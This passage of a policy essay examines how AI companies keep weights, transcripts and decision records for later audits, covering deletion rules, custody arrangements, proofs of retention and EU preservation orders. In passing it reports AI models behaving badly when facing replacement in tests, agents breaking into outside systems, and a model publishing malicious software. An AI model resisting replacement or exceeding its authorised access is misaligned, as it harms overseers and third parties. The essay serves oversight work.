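| EU clinical trials | The trial master file | Thing | 25 years |

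These two regimes can't be copied directly. Working papers and trial files are mostly documents, while the evidence about an AI model includes weights and data that may need special software and sometimes contain material that is illegal to keep. A trial also has a clear end date, whereas a model may stay in use for years while the company changes the filters and instructions around it. The size of the records doesn't justify asking AI companies for less, since a million evaluation transcripts fit on one hard drive. A more important difference is that both older regimes rest on a settled view of what an inspector needs to see, which AI auditing is too new to have.

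### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

No American or European law discussed here clearly requires a company to keep a model's weights after retiring the model. Anthropic, however, promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

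Anthropic gives four reasons for its promise. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models behaved badly when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hopes that a less final form of retirement will make this less likely. Some users are attached to particular models. Researchers still have much to learn from old models. Most speculatively, the models might have interests that matter morally. The promise would help an auditor just as much as a researcher, although Anthropic doesn't list audit as a reason.

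Anthropic calls this step "small and low-cost", and storage prices support that description. Disk space for the 16-bit weights of a hundred models with a trillion parameters each would cost about $8,100 at VDURA's August figure. Running the models is the expensive part, and Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of keeping them available to the public grows roughly in line with their number.

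Anthropic's promise to preserve weights covers only finished models, not intermediate checkpoints, the optimizer state, training data or failed runs. An investigator could therefore test an old Claude model for a newly discovered fault but couldn't use the preserved weights to find out when the fault arose. Anthropic also doesn't promise to keep the filters, instructions and tools that customers had at the time, or software that can still run the weights in twenty years.

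Anthropic also doesn't define "significant" internal use. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI model that the company had not meant to release. Under a promise like Anthropic's, whether OpenAI had to keep it might depend on whether a large safety test counted as significant use. It is also unclear whether a model that only a few partner companies can use counts as public or internal.

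Anthropic also promises to interview each model before retiring it, and to preserve the transcript together with a report on the model's deployment. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6, whose responses included a request to standardise the interviews. This commitment doesn't cover the transcripts of the safety tests Anthropic ran before a model's release, though these would be much more useful to an auditor than the interview.

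The weakest part of Anthropic's promise may be its time limit. The promise expires if the company fails or is broken up, even though auditors would still have questions to answer. Under the EU's clinical trial rules, the duty to keep a file passes to whoever takes it over. Anthropic could do something similar by naming a successor to hold the weights.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to others on request through its programming interface. An auditor can therefore run new tests on a model from March 2024 without asking Anthropic to set anything up, though she can't see its internals. Anthropic says it isn't committing to do the same for every model.

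OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a less formal promise when the company removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. He wrote on X that OpenAI would keep the model's weights on a special hard drive and give them to historians, but he set no date and mentioned no other model. Companies that publish weights, as Google does with Gemma and OpenAI with gpt-oss, don't need to make such a promise for those models because anyone can download and keep a copy. However, they usually don't publish their most capable models.

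## The argument for keeping everything, premise by premise

The law leaves AI companies free to delete most of the record of a training run. A company could instead decide to delete nothing, and there is a simple argument for doing so:

1. Storage is a small part of what a model costs.
2. Nobody can foresee what later auditors will ask.
3. A company can't undo a deletion, but it can always delete a file later.
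4. Keeping files does no harm comparable to losing them.
5. Auditors will be able to find, read and run the files when they need them.
6. So the company should keep everything.

The argument needs all five premises. If keeping a file does serious harm, for example, it hardly matters that the disk was cheap.

### Cheap disks

The premise about cost is well supported for a large company. Even at August 2026 prices, the disks needed to store a thousand full checkpoints of the hypothetical trillion-parameter model would cost about 0.1% of the computing bill, and storing the test transcripts would cost almost nothing.

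For most files from training, storage costs little compared with computing, so the price of disks is a poor reason to delete them. But that doesn't make every file worth keeping. The company should compare the price of the disks with what an auditor might learn from the files, whatever it spent on computing. Keeping everything also means keeping every customer's conversations, which accumulate for as long as the product sells. And disks are only part of the cost of keeping a file.

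### The tapes of the first moonwalk

The best-known record that people wanted only after it was lost is the original television signal from the first moonwalk, on 20 July 1969. NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings* explains how this happened. The camera on the lunar lander filmed ten frames a second, in a format that television stations couldn't broadcast. Ground stations converted the signal, which made the picture much worse. Engineers there also recorded the original signal on about 45 backup tapes and shipped them to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Staff at Goddard reviewed the tapes, decided that the Apollo programme no longer needed the data, and sent them to a records warehouse. In the early 1980s NASA ran short of tape, and the investigators concluded that staff had most likely erased and reused these.

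By the 2000s, engineers could have used digital tools to turn the original signal into a far clearer picture than the one the public saw, which nobody in 1969 had expected. Richard Nafzger, the Goddard engineer who led the search for the tapes, doubts that they would have met any standard of importance at the time, because nobody could do anything more with them.

That strongly supports the premise that future questions are unforeseeable, but Goddard's staff had also asked a narrow question, whether the Apollo programme still needed the data. Schellenberg would have called that the data's primary value. Had they asked whether anyone else might want the only direct recordings of the first moonwalk, they could have said yes without predicting digital video. An AI company similarly can't know which test an auditor will run in 2035, but it can guess that she will be more interested in a model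 that hurt people than in one of 80 short trials of mathematics data.

The Apollo case is also an example chosen in hindsight. Between 1981 and 1983 Goddard withdrew 42,996 boxes of magnetic tape from the warehouse. Apollo tapes fitted about five to a box, so if the other boxes were similar, they held more than 200,000 tapes in total. The famous loss concerns 45 of those. Keeping everything would have saved the moonwalk tapes, but so would a rule to keep the tapes of the first landing. A former manager remembered logbooks that listed every tape and the station that had sent it, so someone could have applied such a rule.

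### What CERN throws away

Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, can't foresee all their questions either, yet they deliberately discard nearly all their data. Up to about a billion collisions a second take place in the Large Hadron Collider's detectors, according to CERN's *Storage*. Strassler (2011) writes in *Dumping Data Overboard* that the experiments erase 99.999% to 99.9999% of their data within a second.

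*Enriching the physics program of the CMS experiment via data scouting* (CMS Collaboration, 2024) describes the two-step selection at one of the detectors. Bunches of protons cross inside the detector up to 30 million times a second. Custom electronics process rough data from each crossing in about four millionths of a second and pass on about 100,000 crossings a second. A bank of computers then analyzes those in more detail and saves a few thousand a second.

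CERN has to discard data because there is too much to store, but an AI company can't give that reason for discarding checkpoints. The CERN physicist Andreas Hoecker told ScienceAlert that keeping all 30 million events a second would take almost 400 exabytes a year. That is more than half the storage Western Digital ships to data centres in a year, at its 2025 rate, and about 28,000 times the size of the hypothetical series of checkpoints.

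A second justification carries over better. Strassler points out that a typical collision only repeats processes that physicists studied long ago, and the collider will produce billions more like it tomorrow. A company can't recover a deleted checkpoint by training again, because the weights will be different, and it can't rerun a past release meeting. Routine training transcripts are much more like collisions. A model may attempt the same kind of task millions of times, and an auditor can learn most of what there is to know about the ordinary attempts from a small fraction of them.

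CERN's selection still loses data, which the CMS physicists say may include interesting low-energy events. By 2011, as the collider grew more intense, they had tightened their selection so much that they could no longer search for some lighter particles. They responded by saving a much smaller record of many more collisions, a method they call *data scouting*. In 2018 the ordinary stream used about 1,000 megabytes a second to record 1,000 events, while the scouting stream used 40 megabytes to record 5,000. The small records contain the particles' energies and directions but no raw data, so nobody can later reconstruct those events with better software.

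The team also *parks* data. In 2018 it saved about 3,000 further events a second to tape in raw form and processed them later, when it had computers free. An AI company could do the same with transcripts by sealing them unread and reading them only if somebody has a question.

Experiments at the collider also keep a tiny fraction of the events they reject, to check that the selection works. A company that deletes transcripts its monitoring software classifies as harmless should likewise keep a random sample of them. If reviewers find a dangerous transcript in the sample, the software is missing some, and the company can stop deleting until it knows why.

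### Deleting it later

NASA searched for the Apollo signal for more than eight years and couldn't recover it. If the tapes had survived, NASA could have erased them at any time. This seems a good reason to keep a file when someone is unsure whether it matters, and decide later.

The fact that deletion can't be undone is a good reason to keep a two-page approval. But keeping a model's weights can also lead to something irreversible, because they can leak. RAND (2024), an American research institute, counts one or perhaps two irreversible leaks of leading models, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Once strangers have copied the weights, deleting the original doesn't undo the leak. Deletion makes a loss certain, whereas keeping the weights only creates a chance of one, so the likelihood of a leak matters a great deal.

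A legal hold can also prevent later deletion. And someone has to decide whether to delete the records, which took more than forty years for Rapport's railroad files.

Deletion also rarely destroys all the information, and how much is lost depends on what other records survive. NASA's searchers found good recordings of the broadcast version in CBS's archives and elsewhere, and a restoration company improved them. The restored recordings are not as good as the original signal, but they show most of what a member of the public would want to know about the moonwalk.

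### Theft

The best case for the premise that keeping everything is harmless is that an archive does no harm if nobody can open it, and a frontier company already has to guard the weights of the models it sells. This assumes that the company gives the archive the same protection as those models.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against real systems. One is to look for additional, less secure copies of sensitive data. A checkpoint that an engineer moved to cheap storage three years ago and forgot about is such a copy. RAND therefore recommends that companies keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems.

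A thief who has the weights can run the model without any restrictions, because the company's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights. The only other requirements RAND names are computing power and the model's architecture, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

A stolen old checkpoint can be more dangerous than a stolen copy of the released version. A checkpoint from before post-training has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a full checkpoint would let the thief continue the training. The missing refusals probably matter less than it seems, since researchers have removed refusals from open models with a little extra training. An old checkpoint is a greater concern if the company removed dangerous knowledge late in training, because the checkpoint would still contain it.

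The companies' defences are not reassuring. RAND grades security from 1 to 5, where level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 4 should stop most operations by capable states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report from 4 December that both companies are at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) cites the same report but puts both below level 3. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (CBS News, 2026). Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of copying its weights, but an archive might have to stay safe for ten years.

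A defender of keeping everything can reply that an archive adds little to the risk of theft the company already runs. Someone who breaks into the vault that holds the company's best current model will take that model and ignore last year's checkpoints. This seems right as long as the old checkpoints are in the same vault. The added risk comes from storing checkpoints elsewhere with weaker security, and from keeping unreleased models that are more capable than the product.

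The company can also make the archive harder to steal from than the product, because nobody needs fast access to it. RAND's security level 4 includes hardware that limits how quickly data can leave. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need 23 days to copy two terabytes of weights, but an auditor running tests inside the archive would wait only four seconds for a million tokens of replies to transfer out.

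Weights also become less valuable to thieves as they age. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, estimates that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, and at constant computing prices, training a model equal to a $500 million one would cost less than $3 million five years later. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2031, but by then a thief will have other ways to get a similar model.

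Documents and logs are harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company's best training methods are spread across its code, documentation and messages, and that a short description can be enough to reveal one. Records of failed trials also help rivals by showing them what not to try. The report's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people see all of it. But an auditor wants to see the code, logs and decisions together, and an archive that makes this easy would also help a spy.

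Even routine transcripts are worth stealing, because rivals can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*. Written reasoning is especially useful for this. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's software through which researchers could move reasoning from one model to another, potentially making distillation cheaper. OpenAI seems to share the concern. Wijk and colleagues had more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report on the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI, citing intellectual property, let them publish only 30.

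### Customers, courts and careful employees

Keeping customers' conversations needs a separate argument, because the people in them never agreed to let them be used as evidence. A company that keeps conversations for auditors can't promise that only auditors will read them, as the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI showed. The simplest way to protect these people is to delete the conversations.

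Companies also fear that their own files will be used against them. If a file proves that managers ignored a warning, the company's embarrassment shouldn't count as a harm, because exposing such failures is a benefit of keeping records. But keeping records can also harm a company that did nothing wrong. It may have to pay lawyers to review ten million messages, and an engineer's bad joke can look like a confession when read aloud in court.

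Employees who expect lawyers to read their messages may write less. In 2024 the federal judge in the US government's monopoly case over Google's search business found that Google had for years told staff to avoid certain antitrust terms in writing, and had left it to them to save chats that were otherwise deleted after a day. Google had no policy of keeping everything, but it expected lawyers to read whatever survived. A policy of keeping everything would create the same expectation about every message.

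An engineer who doubts that a model is safe might raise it over lunch instead of in writing. For an auditor this could be the worst harm, since she could not know what she had missed. There is little evidence on how often this happens at AI companies. A sensible precaution would be to keep records of decisions longer than ordinary chat. The company could add a compulsory section for objections to the release form and keep those objections for many years. It could delete chat after a few months unless someone made a decision in it or a legal hold applies. Archivists who follow Cook would accept that, provided someone checks where managers actually make their decisions.

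### Finding, reading and running old files

NASA's searchers had trouble working out where to look. Forms for letters and reports described the contents in detail, but forms for tapes often listed only "magnetic tapes". When somebody withdrew a box, the card might show "NASA Goddard" instead of a name. Stan Lebar, who had managed the development of the lunar camera, eventually noticed that the Apollo reels were too big for a standard box. That narrowed the search to about 5,000 oversized boxes, and among them he found nine tapes from Apollo 9.

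The searchers also needed a machine that could play the tapes. An Australian engineer had kept a tape in his garage for 36 years, believing it was a copy of the moonwalk tape. The last machine that could play it was in a laboratory at Goddard that was due to close within months, and Nafzger persuaded managers to wait. The tape played well, but it contained test chatter from October 1967 because the engineer had picked up the wrong reel.

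Machines become obsolete predictably enough for archivists to plan ahead. CERN continuously copies its archive to newer tapes, so it never depends on a single surviving tape player. An AI company would have to do the same with its files and the software needed to run them.

Keeping weights usable is easier than it sounds. A model is a long list of numbers and a description of how to multiply them, and a competent programmer could write a new program to run it from a good description. She would also need the tokenizer, the small file that converts text into the numbers the model works on. Without it, the weights are useless for most purposes. To check that the model still runs correctly, the company could store a few hundred prompts with the original replies, rerun the prompts every few years, and compare the results. Exact replay of training would still require the original type of chip.

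Missing context is the more serious problem because nobody can fix it afterwards. A checkpoint labelled "final_v2_fixed" might be the model the company released or one it rejected. An auditor can settle this in minutes if the company kept a hash of the released weights, but otherwise she has to ask people who may have left.

A good new argument for keeping everything is that AI readers can now search more text than any archivist could, as they did, with some mistakes, in the Hugging Face investigation. They can sometimes restore context too, such as by matching an undated message to the run that produced it, but they can't recover a name that nobody recorded. Giving one program access to the whole archive is also a security problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may show people information that the company has deliberately kept from them.

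So the premise holds for labelled text, and for weights if the company also keeps a few small files and tests them. It fails for unlabelled material, and a company that keeps everything will have more unlabelled material than one that had to identify each file.

### A rule for one item at a time

A company that rejects "keep everything" still needs some way to decide. The following rule is the author's illustration, not an established method. Keep an item while

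*p* × *V* × (1 − *s*) > *c* + *q* × *H*

The left side is what the company would lose by deleting the item. *p* is the chance that an audit will need the item, *V* is the value of the answer it would provide, and *s* is the share of that answer a cheaper substitute could supply, such as a sample or a list of hashes. On the right side, *c* is the cost of keeping the item, including staff, *q* is the chance that keeping it leads to harm, and *H* is the size of that harm. Both sides cover the same period, say ten years.

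*V* has to mean the value to everyone. Proof of a company's negligence has negative value to the company, so if it counted only its own interests, it would delete the best evidence first. For the same reason, *H* leaves out the damage to the company from being found out.

Someone who wants to keep everything is in effect using this rule with *s*, *c* and *q* × *H* all set to zero, so every item with any chance of being useful passes. The table uses more realistic values, though every figure in it is invented.

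| | Weights of an unreleased model that misbehaved | Dataset that is unlawful to hold | Ten million routine training transcripts, model in service | The same transcripts, after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 50% | 30% | 20% | 2% |
| *V* | $20 million | $5 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| *s* | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Loss from deleting** | **$7 million** | **$300,000** | **$200,000** | **$20,000** |
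| *c* | $200,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| *q* × *H* | 0.01% × $5 billion = $500,000 | 50% × $50 million = $25 million | 0.5% × $20 million = $100,000 | 0.5% × $5 million = $25,000 |
| **Cost and risk of keeping** | **$700,000** | **$25 million** | **$120,000** | **$40,000** |
| Result | Keep | Delete | Keep all | Keep a sample |

**The unreleased model** resembles the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Deleting it would be a mistake because transcripts can't replace new tests of the model, though a company might well delete a prototype it never meant to sell. This conclusion depends almost entirely on security. If the chance of theft were above about 0.14% instead of 0.01%, the company should delete the weights or, better, move them somewhere safer. The harm from a theft shrinks as other models catch up, so the case for keeping the weights may get stronger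 for a few years, until auditors lose interest.

**The unlawful dataset** fails easily with these figures, but the rule shouldn't decide whether to keep it. If the answer were worth $1 billion, the loss from deleting would rise to $60 million, and the company could use the rule to justify breaking the law. The company must therefore first delete what it may not hold and keep whatever a court has told it to keep, then apply the rule only to the rest. Before deleting the dataset, it can still raise *s* by making a list of hashes and letting an outside expert examine the files.

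**The routine transcripts** are the closest case. At 20,000 tokens each, they would take up less than a terabyte, so disk space hardly matters. The realistic alternative to keeping them all is to keep a random sample of 1%, or 100,000 transcripts. If the model cut corners in a tenth of its attempts, an auditor could estimate that rate from the sample to within about 0.2 percentage points. If it did something alarming in only ten of ten million attempts, the sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. The value of 0.5 for *s* is a rough average of those two situations.

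While customers are using the model, investigators could need any of the transcripts after a serious incident, so the company should keep them all. Some years after the model is retired, investigators are unlikely to need them, but they may still be useful to a rival. The company can then keep the random sample and every transcript that a monitor or a person flagged, and delete the rest.

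## Who decides, who holds the copies and how outsiders can check

The rule for weighing one item at a time includes a record's value to everyone and excludes embarrassment to the company, but the company's own staff would estimate the numbers. If they put the chance of an audit at 2% instead of 20%, the company would keep only a sample of a deployed model's ten million routine transcripts instead of all of them, and nobody could prove that the lower estimate was dishonest.

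### Judging its own files

A company that decides which of its own records to keep has a conflict of interest, because the files an auditor most wants are often the ones that could lose the company a lawsuit. This conflict causes problems even if the company did nothing wrong, as OpenAI's deletion of its two datasets of pirated books shows.

In November 2025 Judge Wang found that the authors suing OpenAI had not established the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from legal advice used to commit a crime or fraud (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again*, 2025). She also wrote that OpenAI's position on whether its reasons for deleting the books were privileged had "shifted several times" (ArcaMax). OpenAI (2025) had denied any "flip-flopping" in a court filing. The ruling did not establish that OpenAI deleted the books to hide them, but outsiders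 can't rule that out, because OpenAI held the files, deleted them and keeps its reasons secret. If someone independent had approved the deletion in 2022, there would be much less to dispute.

There are still good reasons to let the company decide what to keep. An engineer may know that one training run had a bug in its reward code and that the next was the same run with the bug fixed. An outside archivist would see two folders of weights and have to ask the engineer which was which. Giving outsiders copies also creates more places to steal them from, and giving them the code and logs exposes trade secrets.

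These reasons mostly support letting the company hold the files and propose what to keep, but they don't show that it should be able to delete files without asking anyone. An outsider could review a proposed deletion without seeing any model weights, using a list of each file's name, size, origin and the reason for deleting it. American federal agencies already work roughly this way, since their staff draft the retention schedules and the National Archives approves them.

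### Four arrangements

The smallest change is to leave everything with the company and have its **internal audit function** check the deletions. Gomez and colleagues say a company can staff this unit with employees, hire an outside firm, or have an in-house chief audit executive bring in outside specialists. They expect governance reviews to be cheaper than model tests and to stay valid for longer. Checking deletions should be among the cheaper reviews. Each quarter, the unit could compare 50 randomly chosen deletions from a log with the retention schedule. If a tenth of all deletions broke the schedule, the chance that the sample included none of them would be about 0.5%.

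The unit reports to the board, which helps if a team leader wants a file deleted but not if the board wants it deleted. Gomez and colleagues also cite AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett's warning that real independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders. If the company is failing, its managers can close the unit to save money.

In **third-party escrow**, an outside agent holds a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. Software companies have used this for decades. For example, a payroll software firm deposits its source code with an agent, who releases it to a customer if the firm goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Since 1988, American bankruptcy law has let such a customer keep its rights under the licence and the related escrow agreement. An auditor has no such licence, so she might not have that protection, and the contract would have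 to deal with bankruptcy in some other way.

Deposits can also be useless, for example because a file is missing, so escrow agents offer to test them by building the program from the deposited code. The equivalent for a model would be to load the weights and check that they reproduce some stored replies.

Patent law has a closer parallel. An inventor can't always describe a microorganism well enough for others to reproduce it, so under the Budapest Treaty of 1977 she can deposit a living sample with a recognised institution. She promises not to withdraw it, and the institution must keep it for at least 30 years and for at least five years after the last request for a sample. Model weights are similar because no written description can replace them. But they are much more attractive to steal, so an escrow agent that held weights from several AI companies would need better security than many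 of those companies have.

A **government body or archive** could hold the copy instead. In the United States, a licensed gun dealer who closes without a successor must send the sales records to the federal firearms bureau, so that police can still trace a weapon. A similar rule could preserve a failed AI company's test records and decision papers. Weights are a harder case, because a security agency with a copy of every frontier model might be tempted to use them, and the government may itself be a customer with its own reasons to avoid an audit.

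Under **split custody**, the company holds the files and an outsider holds their hashes. In 1995, the American firm Surety began doing something similar for its customers' documents, combining their hashes into one and printing it every week in the classified advertisements of *The New York Times*, where nobody could change it afterwards. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of a thousand checkpoints would fit in 32 kilobytes. A thief who stole them couldn't use them to run the models. The outsider also has a dated list of the files, so the company can't later pretend that one of them never existed.

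| Arrangement | Who can delete | Who can open | If the company fails or is sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company custody with internal audit | The company; the audit unit can object to the board | The company and anyone it admits | The buyer or bankruptcy trustee gets the files and may discard them |
| Third-party escrow | The company and the agent together, if the contract requires both | Whoever the contract names | The agent still has its copy, provided somebody has paid for storage in advance |
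| Government body or archive | The government, under its own schedule | Officials, courts and perhaps approved researchers | The copy survives |
| Split custody | The company, though it can't hide the loss if the outsider asks for the file | The company and anyone it admits | The hashes survive, but the files may not |

Audit records may be as much at risk when an AI company is sold as when it goes bankrupt. The buyer wants the newest model and the engineers, and has little reason to pay for storing five-year-old test logs that could only bring it lawsuits. A bankruptcy trustee works for the creditors and probably wouldn't pay for storage either. The sale contract or the law has to transfer the duty to keep the records to the new owner, as EU law does for clinical trial files.

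A company should be able to delete a model that turns out, after release, to be extremely dangerous, for instance because it can help build biological weapons. *Model weight preservation*, an essay mostly about the welfare of AI models, quotes the mathematician Olle Häggström, who argues that keeping such a model's weights might be reckless, since an outsider could steal them or an AI could copy them outside the company. Deletion should require the agreement of someone outside the company, and both parties should sign a record of the reason.

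A company could combine these arrangements according to how attractive each record is to thieves. It could keep the weights itself under split custody, and put the decision papers, test transcripts and lists of hashes in escrow. These documents can still reveal trade secrets, so the company should encrypt them first. It could divide the key among itself, the escrow agent and an independent auditor so that any two of them together can open the files. If the company disappeared, the other two could still read them.

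### Showing that a file still exists

A hash commitment lets an auditor confirm that a file she receives is unchanged, but until she receives it, no outsider can tell whether the company still has the file. Suppose the company commits to a two-terabyte file of weights in 2026, and an outsider who holds the hash asks about the file in 2031. The company could copy the hash from an old email and send it, even if it had deleted the weights in 2027.

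*Proof of retention* is a proposal to close this gap by having the company answer a new question about the file at regular intervals. A simple version works like this:

1. When the company archives the file, an auditor makes up 120 secret random numbers.
2. For each one, she puts the number in front of the file, hashes the two together and writes down the answer. She leaves with the numbers and answers, which take up a few kilobytes, and no copy of the file.
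3. Each month for ten years, she sends the company one of the numbers.
4. The company puts that number in front of the file, hashes them and returns the result. If it matches her answer, the company still has the file.

The company can't prepare the answer in advance because it doesn't know the number, and it can't compute the answer without reading the whole file, which takes a few hours from an ordinary disk. The number has to come before the file because, with common hash functions, the company could otherwise hash the file once, save the program's half-finished state, delete the file and still answer every question.

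In this version, everyone else has to trust the auditor. In a public version, the company cuts the file into 500 million blocks of four kilobytes each, combines the blocks' hashes pair by pair into a single hash, and publishes that hash. Each month a public lottery picks 300 blocks. The company publishes those blocks, along with the intermediate hashes that connect them to the published hash, so anyone can check them against it. If the company had deleted 1% of the blocks, the first month's check would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it had deleted only 0.1%, the chance would be 26% in the first month and 97% within a year.

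With this method, the company reveals only 1.2 megabytes of the weights each month, and more elaborate proofs can avoid revealing any. Cryptographers have worked on such methods, called "proofs of retrievability", since at least 2007, so the mathematics already exists. Unlike escrow, the method creates no extra copy for anyone to steal. It would let outsiders check Anthropic's promise to keep its models' weights, which they can't do at present.

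A company could cheat by registering two terabytes of random numbers instead of a checkpoint and proving every month that it still has them. An auditor therefore has to run the model at registration and confirm that it is the one the company tested or released. If the registered file is encrypted and the company loses the key, it can still pass every monthly check with a file that nobody can read. The checks also cover only registered checkpoints, so the auditor needs a list of all the training runs to find any that the company left out.

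### Keeping the file and refusing access

Suppose a company has passed every monthly check for five years. An auditor then asks to run one of its retired models, which is suspected of helping someone commit a serious crime, and the company refuses. The company's proofs are all valid, but the auditor can't learn from them what the model does.

If a company refuses to hand over the weights, proofs that it still has them weaken its position. It can't tell a judge that it lost the weights, and a judge who orders it to produce them knows that it can obey. If the proofs stop a week after the request, that is useful evidence too. But a company that refuses every request shouldn't get credit for being ready for an audit.

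In the EU, the power to open the archive can come from the AI Act, which lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what the Commission may request, including the weights, the source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. Article 92 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the Commission's request to mention the fines for refusing.

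Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power, so it wouldn't help an academic or an injured customer. It also may not cover an internal model like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, because the Act exempts research.

When a company registers a file, it could list the events that would allow access to it, such as a death, a court order or a request from the board's auditors, and name the people who could then run it on the company's premises. These terms are easier to agree to before anyone knows which model will cause trouble.

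### Holds after an incident

In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit can place a legal hold on its routine deletion, or a judge can order one. Federal investigators can also, without going to a judge, require a provider of online communication services to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again. This power would more readily cover a suspect's chats than the company's own test logs.

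Court orders can come late and cover too much. The order to keep ChatGPT's logs came more than sixteen months after *The New York Times* sued, and it covered nearly every user. OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that the order disregarded the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users.

An AI company can preserve evidence better by starting a narrow hold on deletion whenever a serious alert goes off. In the Hugging Face case, an automatic hold after the alert on 27 June would have protected the agents' earlier messages before OpenAI replaced the server in early July. Someone outside the team involved, such as the internal auditor, should decide when to lift the hold, because staff who misjudged an alert have a reason to let the evidence expire.

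### The Commission's order on Grok

The European Commission has used its power to order a company to preserve records in at least one case about an AI product. In January 2026 it told the platform X to keep all internal documents and data about its chatbot Grok until the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* (2026). Grok had been producing sexual images of real people, including children. The Commission had not yet opened an investigation into this and described the order as preventive. It opened one on 26 January, as it announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

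The order extended one from January 2025, in which the Commission told X to preserve records of changes to its algorithms throughout that year (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission seeks more information from X on algorithms*). Both orders are based on the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms and search engines. Article 72 lets the Commission make the largest of these services keep any documents it needs to assess whether they comply (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1201* (2023), the Commission must set the scope and period of retention, and can extend the period if necessary.

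It may soon need to, because the Grok order expires on 31 December 2026. In early December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the investigation as a test that the Commission had yet to pass. The order is addressed to X as a platform, so it is also unclear whether it covers the checkpoints and training logs of xAI, the company that developed Grok.

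The Commission has not publicly announced a similar order to OpenAI or Anthropic, although agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

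The Digital Services Act would be of limited help in these cases. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission could then order OpenAI to keep documents about how ChatGPT meets those duties, but such an order would be hard to extend to tests of an unreleased model on hacking tasks. Claude was not among the services designated that day.

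The July regulation on AI Act procedures contains no retention power like the one used against X. But it lets the Commission take urgent interim measures before proceedings begin, if it sees signs of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market. The Commission might try to use such a measure to stop a company deleting logs, but it would have to explain how the deletion itself risked serious damage to those interests.

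The same regulation gives companies a reason to keep the logs anyway. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each step it takes, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Any time spent in court is added to that. A company could therefore be fined in July 2036 over tests it ran in July 2026, and if it had deleted the transcripts after three years, it might have little evidence left to defend itself.

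## A retention schedule worked out for one model

The retention schedule below is an illustration for the hypothetical company with the trillion-parameter model. Its periods are judgements, and another company might reasonably choose different ones.

### Three decisions and their records

The schedule follows macroappraisal by starting with three decisions an auditor would want to examine: what to train on, when to stop training, and whether to release the model.

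Stopping training includes choosing which version of the model to keep. Anthropic describes such a choice in its alignment assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. It had trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks where only giving up earned a reward. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. In one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

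To review that choice, an auditor would need the weights and test results of both versions, the employees' comments and a record of who decided. If the company keeps only the weights it released, the auditor can't compare the two versions.

Gomez and colleagues list 13 kinds of evidence that an internal auditor might ask for. Eleven of them fit the three decisions:

| Decision | Records that document it | Evidence that Gomez and colleagues list |
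|---|---|---|
| What to train on | Waivers for particular sources; data manifest; training text; filtering code | Data lineage records; privacy assessments; filtering logs |
| When to stop, and which version to keep | Approval to start the run; checkpoints; settings; training transcripts; test results for each candidate | Weights at defined checkpoints; change logs; bias tests |
| Whether to release | Evaluation transcripts; scoring code; minutes; objections; sign-off | Safety framework; board minutes; limits on acceptable risk; red-team reports; dangerous-capability tests |

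The other two, security logs and incident reports, cover the period after release. The approvals and waivers in the middle column follow the recommendations of Ojewale and colleagues.

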